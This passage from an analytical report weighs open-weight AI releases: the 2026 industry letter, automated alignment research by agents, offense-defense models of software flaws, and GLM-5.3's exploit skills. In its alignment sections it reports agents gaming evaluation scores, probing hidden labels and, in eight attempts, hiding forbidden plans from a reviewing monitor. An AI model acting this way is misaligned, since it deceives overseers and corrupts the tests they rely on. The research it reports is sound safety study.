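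Repairs spread differently too. People who use a faulty web browser want the fix because the fault exposes them to attack. Users of a model that writes insecure code will probably install a better version for the same reason. But someone who wants to misuse a model benefits from weak safeguards and will keep the old copy. People can also make a model less safe by modifying it, and they have published thousands of models with disabled safeguards.

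Scrutiny is therefore a better argument for letting outsiders inspect models than for letting everyone keep a copy. It is strongest for models without dangerous capabilities, because old copies of them do little harm.

### The industry letter of July 2026

All four claims appear in an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The release of Kimi K3 had led the Trump administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. According to Lichtenberg (2026), 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory to decline to sign.

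Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. On security, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They ask the government to fund computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared data and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions", but don't explain what evidence would show that a restriction was no longer premature.

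The letter also defends distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique, while condemning unlawful copying. OpenAI signed the letter even though, as Semafor reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government to act against Chinese companies that distil their models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In his view, forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American developers from competition but would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses the ban would cover. He proposed tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models,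 open or closed.

Amodei disputed the letter's main security claim. He thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more, and gave biology as his example, because a defence against a new virus can take years to deploy. He wanted testing to settle the question before release, but didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, so support for harmless models may soon exclude the most capable ones. Compulsory tests could then act much like a ban on the strongest open releases. Amodei also accepted that China would have to take part for the tests to work.

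Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has supported access and warned about its effects. On 23 July, the day before the letter appeared, he told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to Forlini. In mid-August, he predicted in *The Defender’s Window* that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably speed up threats significantly. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified the model as GLM-5.3. Brockman didn't mention the letter or call for restrictions. He urged organisations to start at once to use AI to find and fix their flaws, and said OpenAI had begun releasing its own cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage. That policy fits poorly with the idea that defenders gain more than attackers as soon as everyone has the same model.

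Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that people run. Forlini notes that users of open models could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, would welcome lower prices. Tom's Hardware found that all the model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights. Chinese developers also have commercial reasons for openness. Uren recounts that a product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that openness was necessary for people to use the company's models.

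Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, earns its money from closed models, and free competitors could push down its prices. Uren also repeats a claim from a source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. Amodei's denial applies only to Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google sell closed models too, and they signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer, since it had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. Signing also required little of either company, because the letter commits no one to publishing weights and both can keep their strongest models closed.

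## What would alignment researchers outside the leading laboratories gain?

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as people intend, and to detect when the models don't. Many work for the companies that build the strongest models, while others work in universities, charities and government institutes.

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model by examining its internal activity or retraining it to see what goes wrong. This requires the model's weights, though a small model is often enough. They can also have the model propose and run experiments. For this they need a strong model but not its weights, since anyone can pay to use a closed one.

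### Open models as the subject of research

Some research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave in general, requires access to the model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to the general misbehaviour. Developers could watch for this pattern as a warning sign. To make the model learn only the narrow habit, the researchers had to add a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The general habit fitted the training data better and held up better when disturbed, which helps explain why models learn it.

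Researchers also build deliberately flawed models, called model organisms, to test whether their methods can find a known flaw. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announces an open-source copy of one from an "auditing game", in which teams try to discover a hidden goal trained into a model. Anyone can try a new method on the public copy and compare the result with earlier ones.

Developers of closed models also frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open-weight models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. All projects in Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers use open-weight models. Stephen Casper studies how easily people can strip a model's safeguards, but in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* he still considers the benefit of open weights to safety research very large. Some questions require training data as well as weights. Ai2, a research institute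 that publishes both for its Olmo models, describes a study of how models reason about drug names in which researchers had to search the training text.

Open-weight models can't show outsiders what is happening inside the strongest closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, see those models' internals or training data. This matters because tests that alter a model's internal activity can reveal dangerous abilities that no prompt brings out, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes. A company could allow such tests without publishing anything, by running them on its own servers or inviting evaluators to its offices, though detailed access can still help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

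### Agents as alignment researchers: the weak-to-strong study

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents researched weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open-weight models from the Chinese Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, but it could learn only from the teacher's labels, which were often wrong. The team scored each training method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

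PGR = (student's score with the weak teacher − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student would get 80% right after learning from correct labels. If the student gets 75% right after learning from the teacher's labels, it has gained 15 of the possible 20 percentage points, so its PGR is 0.75.

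Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, including computing. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and could read the others' findings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans.

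The agents ran on a closed model, but they needed access to the weights of the models they studied. One method they found (PGR 0.75) keeps the training examples whose labels fit the way the student represents them internally. Another (PGR 0.93) searches the student's internal activity for a direction that separates true from false.

The comparison with the humans overstates the agents' advantage, because the humans tuned existing methods and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring server, so they may have fitted their methods to the test. Results on other tasks are a better measure of the methods. The best method reached 0.94 when the student had to check mathematics but only 0.47 when it had to check code, which was still double the human score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the second-best method reached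 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

The team also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a model in commercial use. The gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only that method, with a simple scoring technique, so a better attempt might still succeed.

The agents also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted hidden labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries but had not predicted any of the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

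### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's next study, in August, covered a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery, power seeking, invented facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each, they picked a small open-weight model (two to seven billion parameters) that showed it clearly.

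Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate AI monitor checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the training method.

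Each test measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. The method's score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. A geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to long simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

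The researchers also paid 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20% on average, although the best human proposal came much closer. Starting the agents with a human proposal made no difference to their results.

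The agents again had large advantages, since their result was the best of about 150 attempts and the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. The scoring rule especially penalises first attempts, because failing any one test reduces the whole score to zero, and an agent could see the zero and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

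An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the fixes also lowered instruction-following scores on all ten models, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The study's check for lost ability passed these methods because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points. The monitors also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden.

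In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 aligned an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Even so, the result is better than what the weak-to-strong study achieved on a production model.

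### Could open-weight agents do the same work?

Anthropic has published the code for both studies, and most of the models studied are free to download. As of early December 2026, however, nobody appears to have published a replication that uses open-weight agents as the researchers. The closest evidence comes from tests in which agents try to make models more capable.

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. They had eight high-end chips, no internet access and up to about nine days. On PostTrainBench, the test in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small model, *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores for several of the same models:

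| Model | Weights | PostTrainBench score | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.8 (from Z.ai) | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 32.9 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 36.2 | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32.0 | 52.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 31.7 | 20.3% |

Opus 4.8 did the research in the August study. Kimi K3 matches it on one test and beats it on the other, so an outside group could probably run a similar study with Kimi K3. But Prime Intellect's results vary a good deal between runs, and GLM-5.3, which does well on PostTrainBench, produced no valid record.

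The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In March 2026 *PostTrainBench* gave GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model, a score of 7.5% for training small models, no better than leaving them untrained. With a tool that helps an agent create training data, the same model later scored 33.4%. *TrainExplorer* raised GLM-5.2 from 31.7 to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol, by having agents consult a library of over 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time. Outside groups can build such tools themselves, but a model small enough to run on a modest computer can't yet do the work. *AutoTrainess* (2026) tried one with 35 billion parameters and found it inadequate.

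### What outsiders lack

Price is a weak reason to want open weights for this work. In the August study each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours cost about $960. A group that used a free model instead would save at most that much per failure, and it would have to pay for chips to run the model. Open weights would, however, protect a group from losing access to its model partway through a project. A company may have to withdraw a closed model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June.

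Ideas are not scarce either, at least for problems with a clear score. Prime Intellect reported that nearly all the models found the same winning ideas. The better models repeated doubtful experiments, kept small gains that weaker models threw away, and retried failed ideas when circumstances changed.

Computing power is a more serious limit. A university can afford half-hour experiments on small models, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Observing those failures reliably would take many long runs, which few groups outside the leading companies could afford.

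Outsiders also lack access to the models that matter most. A new kind of misbehaviour may appear first in a closed model, and Chen and colleagues warn that it may have been too slight in weaker models to prompt anyone to write a test for it. Researchers limited to downloaded models would then have to wait for an open-weight model that behaves the same way, which may never happen if those models are trained differently.

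Reliable judgement is the hardest thing to obtain from these models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model for each question, plus computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' results as conference reviewers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

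The agents had done all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They asked other AI systems to review their work, and the reviewers pointed out many of the same faults. The agents then added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments. They spent less than half their budget. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all these failings on one of the questions. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test Opus 5 and Fable 5 next, and those models may do better.

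The same model had outscored 28 researchers in the August study, where people had already decided what to measure and the agent only had to improve the score. Open-weight agents could therefore help outsiders keep pace on known, measurable failures in small models. They would help much less with deciding what to measure, or with knowing whether a good score means a model is safe.

### When nobody notices the mistakes

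Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that poor judgement could make automated alignment research dangerous. In the plan they examine, a company uses today's agents to study its next model and combines the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the model is to be free of scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate could be badly wrong, they argue, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

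Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply, which people often do badly. If a developer trains agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Humans may hardly think to look for some of these mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", which would reveal the test to the model under study.

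Adding more studies may not help, because the studies can share a flaw. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Agents that are copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share assumptions.

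In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research a company might release a dangerous model before anyone found the error. A careless developer with a downloaded model could make the same error with less review.

Chen and colleagues reply that their own work is comparatively safe to automate, because tests fixed in advance decide whether a method works. This addresses the worry about scoring, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests capture the kinds of deception that matter. In the August study, training against only one test produced no general improvement.

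The argument of Bowkis and colleagues also implies that outsiders can help, because separate groups that use different models and methods are less likely to share a company's blind spots. If a hundred groups all used Kimi K3, though, they would share many blind spots with each other. Universities could already run the experiments that Bowkis and colleagues suggest, in which non-experts use AI help to judge work that experts can check afterwards.

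### The same tools speed up capability research

Critics of open release can object that a model able to do alignment research can also make other models more powerful. *TrainExplorer*, for example, uses an open-weight model to improve small models' skills in mathematics, coding and other areas, and its introduction presents this as a step towards AI that improves itself. Someone could adapt Anthropic's public code for the August study to do the same with little change, by replacing the deception tests with mathematics tests. In October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues used automated research to produce harmful training data.

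Capability research may also gain more than alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues note that a developer can usually measure a new ability directly, which suits agents that work by trying things and scoring the results. If agents made measurable work ten times faster and changed nothing else, a capability project that spends 90% of its time on measurable work would go 5.3 times as fast, while an alignment project that spends 50% of its time on it would go 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has measured the real shares, but Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

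Supporters can reply that the leading companies already have better models and tools than any open release would give them. Publishing weights would therefore do little to speed up those companies but would help outsiders a good deal, and outsiders' safety techniques often end up in closed models. This argument is persuasive for Anthropic and OpenAI, but less so for developers some months behind them, who could use a released model to catch up. Keeping the weights private wouldn't stop those developers, though, as long as they can pay to use a closed model that does the same work.

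Better tests would bring benefits more specific to alignment than better agents would. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing tests on which agents can improve their scores without cheating. Outside researchers can design and check many of those tests on the small open-weight models they already have.

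## If attackers and defenders share the same tools, who gains more?

When attackers and defenders have equally good tools for finding software flaws, theory suggests that attackers gain as long as the tools find only some of the flaws, and that defenders can gain once the tools find nearly all of them. But defenders benefit at that stage only if they fix most of the flaws they find, and in much open-source software they are far from doing so.

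### Why the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment by the same proportion. In one of their examples, a country builds a wall along only half its border, so an attacker can go through the gap. Doubling the spending closes the gap, which makes the wall much more than twice as effective.

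Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern in a model of zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about and the software's maintainers don't. When neither side searches much, the two rarely find the same flaws, so nearly every flaw an attacker finds is a zero-day. More searching by both sides therefore gives attackers more zero-days at first. But a program has a finite number of flaws, so once defenders have found most of them, attackers have few left to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

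Defenders gain in the end only if they can cover every point an attacker might use. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because very large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, about two missiles out of 10 get past, and about 20 out of 100. In that case, attackers keep gaining as both sides spend more.

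### A program with 1,000 flaws

A short calculation shows how much depends on repairs. Let V be the number of flaws in a program. Attackers find a share a of them, defenders find a share d, and defenders fix a share p of what they find before attackers can use it. Attackers find V × a flaws, but defenders have already fixed a share d × p of those, which leaves:

usable flaws = V × a × (1 − d × p)

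With p = 1, this formula is the same as Garfinkel and Dafoe's. It assumes that the two sides search independently, that the program gains no new flaws, that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, and that p doesn't depend on how many flaws defenders find. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real software.

Take a program with 1,000 flaws, where each side finds 20% and defenders fix half of what they find in time. Attackers find 200 flaws and can use 180 of them. If better tools let each side find 80%, attackers can use 480. If defenders also fixed everything they found, attackers could use only 160. The table gives the number of usable flaws for other values:

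| Share of flaws each side finds | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 196 | 180 | 164 | 160 |
| 50% | 475 | 375 | 275 | 250 |
| 80% | 736 | 480 | 224 | 160 |
| 100% | 900 | 500 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose software has V flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share x of them, and defenders fix a share p of the flaws they find in time. The number of usable flaws is then V × (x − p × x²), which peaks at x = 1/(2p). If defenders fix everything they find, the number peaks when each side finds half the flaws, and better tools help defenders from then on. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, the number keeps rising until each side finds every flaw, so every improvement in the tools helps attackers. If each side starts by finding 20% of the flaws, tools that find every flaw leave defenders better off only if defenders fix more than five-sixths of the flaws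 in time.

Programmers also keep adding new flaws, so defenders may never run out of flaws to fix. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a queue in which new flaws wait for repair while a growing number of attackers target each one. In this model, the average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive).

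In the paper's numerical example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises spare patching capacity to 1.20 and the discovery rate to 0.50. But the number of attackers now grows at a rate of 0.55, because attackers attract others twice as fast while leaving at the same rate as before. This exceeds the discovery rate, so the average number of exploits per flaw has no upper limit.

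That result comes from rare flaws that stay open for a very long time, and from the assumption that attackers never lose interest. When Cosandal and colleagues assumed that interest fades, the average stayed finite. In both cases, they conclude that defenders with a fixed budget do best by making discovery and spare patching capacity equally fast.

### When both sides find the same flaws

People who use the same AI tools tend to find the same flaws. According to the documentation of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, anyone who finds a bug with AI help should treat it as public, because several researchers often report such bugs on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication".

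This overlap can help defenders. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that fixing the flaws defenders found took little away from attackers, who were unlikely to have found the same ones. His argument weakens as the two sides' discoveries overlap more. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that automated tools might increase the overlap and showed that this would favour defenders. If both sides find the same 800 flaws and defenders fix 90% of them in time, attackers can use 80, compared with 224 if the searches were independent.

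But defenders have to scan and repair first. If attackers scan first, they can use all 800 flaws until the fixes arrive. Overlap also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret during repairs. Anthropic follows the industry convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This delay protects users less if an attacker can use the same model to find the flaw in the meantime.

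*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this race as a game in which a laboratory decides when each side gets a new model. Giving it to both at once didn't help defenders and could hurt them, while giving it to defenders first did help. The result is similar in the flaw model. If defenders can find 80% of the flaws while attackers still find 20%, and defenders fix half of what they find, attackers can use 120 flaws, compared with 180 before the new tools and 480 once both sides have them. Some of the paper's numbers are based on estimates by a panel of language models, so its result is better evidence that a head start helps than of how much.

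Attackers and defenders using the same model may find different flaws, because its results vary from run to run. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) discusses a campaign in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview a thousand times. The run that found the campaign's best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker who pays for more runs may therefore find flaws that a defender with the same model missed.

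### Finding flaws is cheaper than fixing them

Pesoli and his co-authors study the costs of turning a suspected flaw into a finished repair. Someone has to generate a report, check that the flaw is real, show how serious it is, prepare and test a fix, and review and release it. AI has made the first step much cheaper. A campaign of a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800.

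Checking reports can cost as much as generating them. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of flaws in the Firefox browser, and its developer, Mozilla, accepted 22 as real security flaws. Reviewers read about five reports for each one Mozilla accepted. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if each report takes an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking all 112 costs between $5,600 and $56,000. This is a rough illustration because Mozilla didn't publish the hours its staff spent, and it leaves out the cost of preparing, reviewing and releasing the fixes.

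In open-source projects, volunteers do much of this work, and cheaper AI doesn't give them more time. If the maintainers of the program with 1,000 flaws have time to fix only 100, they fix half of the 200 they find with weaker tools. With better tools they find 800 but still fix 100, so p falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Attackers then have 720 usable flaws, four times as many as before.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in other people's software, shows how far repairs can lag behind discovery. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or about 6% (company count, carried by Openwall, 2026, which runs a security mailing list). Some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

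*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the backlog was still large in September. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed 2,736 and marked 202 as fixed, while a separate company dashboard gave 421. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws. The share fixed isn't a direct measure of p, because some findings are false alarms and attackers may never find many of the others. But 18 of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people had found at least some of them independently.

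Well-organised projects can do much better. Mozilla used its existing system for removing duplicates, testing patches and preparing releases to fix 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that rely on open-source software to check their findings and write patches before contacting maintainers. They would judge this work by accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time.

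Attackers don't have to worry about whether a patch will break something, but they have their own costs, and for many purposes stealing a password is cheaper than obtaining an exploit. In one experiment, several hundred attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude exploits for Firefox, which worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's protections. A complete attack on a modern phone is worth far more. In 2024, one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day.

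### The patch gap

A published security fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their machines, and this delay is called the patch gap. During that time, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out how to exploit the flaw. This once took days or weeks, but Landolt and colleagues report that it now takes hours.

Attackers can learn about a flaw they hadn't found by studying its published fix. Suppose each side has found 20% of the same 1,000 flaws, and defenders publish fixes for 100 of theirs. If the searches were independent, attackers already know about 20 of those 100 and can learn about the other 80 or so from the fixes. Users who install the fixes are safe from all 100 flaws, but those who wait are in more danger than before.

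AI can speed up writing and testing a patch, but users still have to install it. Hospitals and factories may hesitate to restart important machines, and some old devices will never receive another update. For those devices p is zero, so if attackers' tools improve from finding 20% of the flaws to finding 80%, the number of flaws they can use rises from 200 to 800, however good the defenders' tools are. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic long-run result depends on companies investing in defence.

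### Other advantages on each side

An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so reducing the number from 480 to 180 might not prevent a break-in. But many networks have several layers of defence, and an attacker has to get through all of them before anyone notices. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) found that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect intruders compared with how quickly intruders get past each layer.

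For example, if an attacker has a 40% chance of getting through each of five layers, a single attack succeeds about 1% of the time, and 100 attacks have a 64% chance of at least one success. If better tools raise the chance at each layer to 50%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks rises to 96%. Adding two more layers would lower it to 54%. Defenders can also slow attackers by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts, though attackers often work slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

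Defenders have a program's source code, its tests and the authority to release a new version, though attackers can read the code too if the program is open source. Defenders can also remove many similar flaws at once, for example by replacing an unsafe function throughout a program. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows how much this could help. Suppose a program's flaws fall into ten groups, each round of searching has at least a 10% chance of finding a flaw from any given group, and one repair clears the whole group. Defenders then need at most 100 rounds on average to clear all ten groups, whether each contains five flaws or 500. If a repair clears the group only half the time, the limit rises to 200.

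Incomplete repairs are a problem for defenders. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) found that in 92 of 524 checks on AI agents' defensive work, the original exploit no longer worked but another one did.

### Which attackers gain from published weights

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from each other (counterfactual possession), and on whether they have the skill and resources to absorb and apply it. Attackers with the same tools therefore don't all benefit equally. The benefit to defenders depends on whether publication leads more people to look for a solution, whether an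 effective one exists, and how easily it spreads.

By these standards, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the maintainers have had time to prepare a patch, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and a patch can remove it completely and spread over the internet. Other fields have no such fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Biology can be harder still, since some viruses have no vaccine.

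Publishing the weights of a model that finds flaws helps attackers more than publishing a single flaw, because they can keep using the model to find new flaws even if defenders patch each one. The attackers who gain most can use the published knowledge but couldn't produce it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Published weights particularly help people who can't afford to train a model. A research-automating model probably widens this zone, because it does much of the work that attackers once needed training to do. A criminal group with some skill and a few servers may gain a great deal, while an intelligence agency with its own experts gains less, as does a thief who can't afford to run a large model.

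*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that anyone reviewing a release name the groups it would affect and list the other ways each could get the same capability. The reviewer should also say what protection defenders can put in place, and by when. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the argument that someone else will publish soon, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like everyone in the field to make.

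Many attackers can already pay for a closed model, but using one is risky because the company may be watching and keeps records of what its customers ask. An investigation can later use those records to uncover an attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had limited attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run in private, on eight data-centre chips (*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*).

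Monitoring how a model is used can deter attackers from searching for flaws, while defenders can keep searching as before. The number of usable flaws is proportional to the share of flaws that attackers find, so if fear of exposure halves that share, it also halves the number of usable flaws. Publishing the weights removes this protection for any attacker able to run the model.

It's unclear how much attackers had held back. Saxe acknowledges that they had already used closed models in real operations. A reader of his essay wondered why DeepSeek's already powerful V4 models had not become more popular with attackers. The reader guessed that large models are hard to set up, and that attackers who rent access to them from another company risk being monitored again.

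Saxe supports wide access for defenders by pointing out that defenders had fixed flaws found by frontier models far faster than attackers had exploited new zero-days. The Glasswing backlog is consistent with this, since a flaw can stay unfixed for months without anyone attacking it. But attackers with a private copy of a capable model can search for the many flaws still in that backlog.

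## What happened to cybersecurity once capable open models were released?

Attacks by people using AI rose sharply in the autumn of 2026, soon after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That model builds working exploits about as often as April's best closed model did. British officials say attackers used cheap open models as well as illicit access to other models, but nobody has shown how much each contributed to the rise. That autumn's most alarming flaws, in the programming language PHP, were found through a closed model.

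Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai had trained these skills by having the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Anyone could download the model from the end of August, and the months since are the closest thing to a test of what such a release does.

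### How good GLM-5.3 is at attack

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. In one test, ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and tries to write an exploit for it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

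The other test had 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, so Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had published a cooler assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. The published results look inconsistent until one sees what each tester counted:

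| Tester | What the tester counted | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
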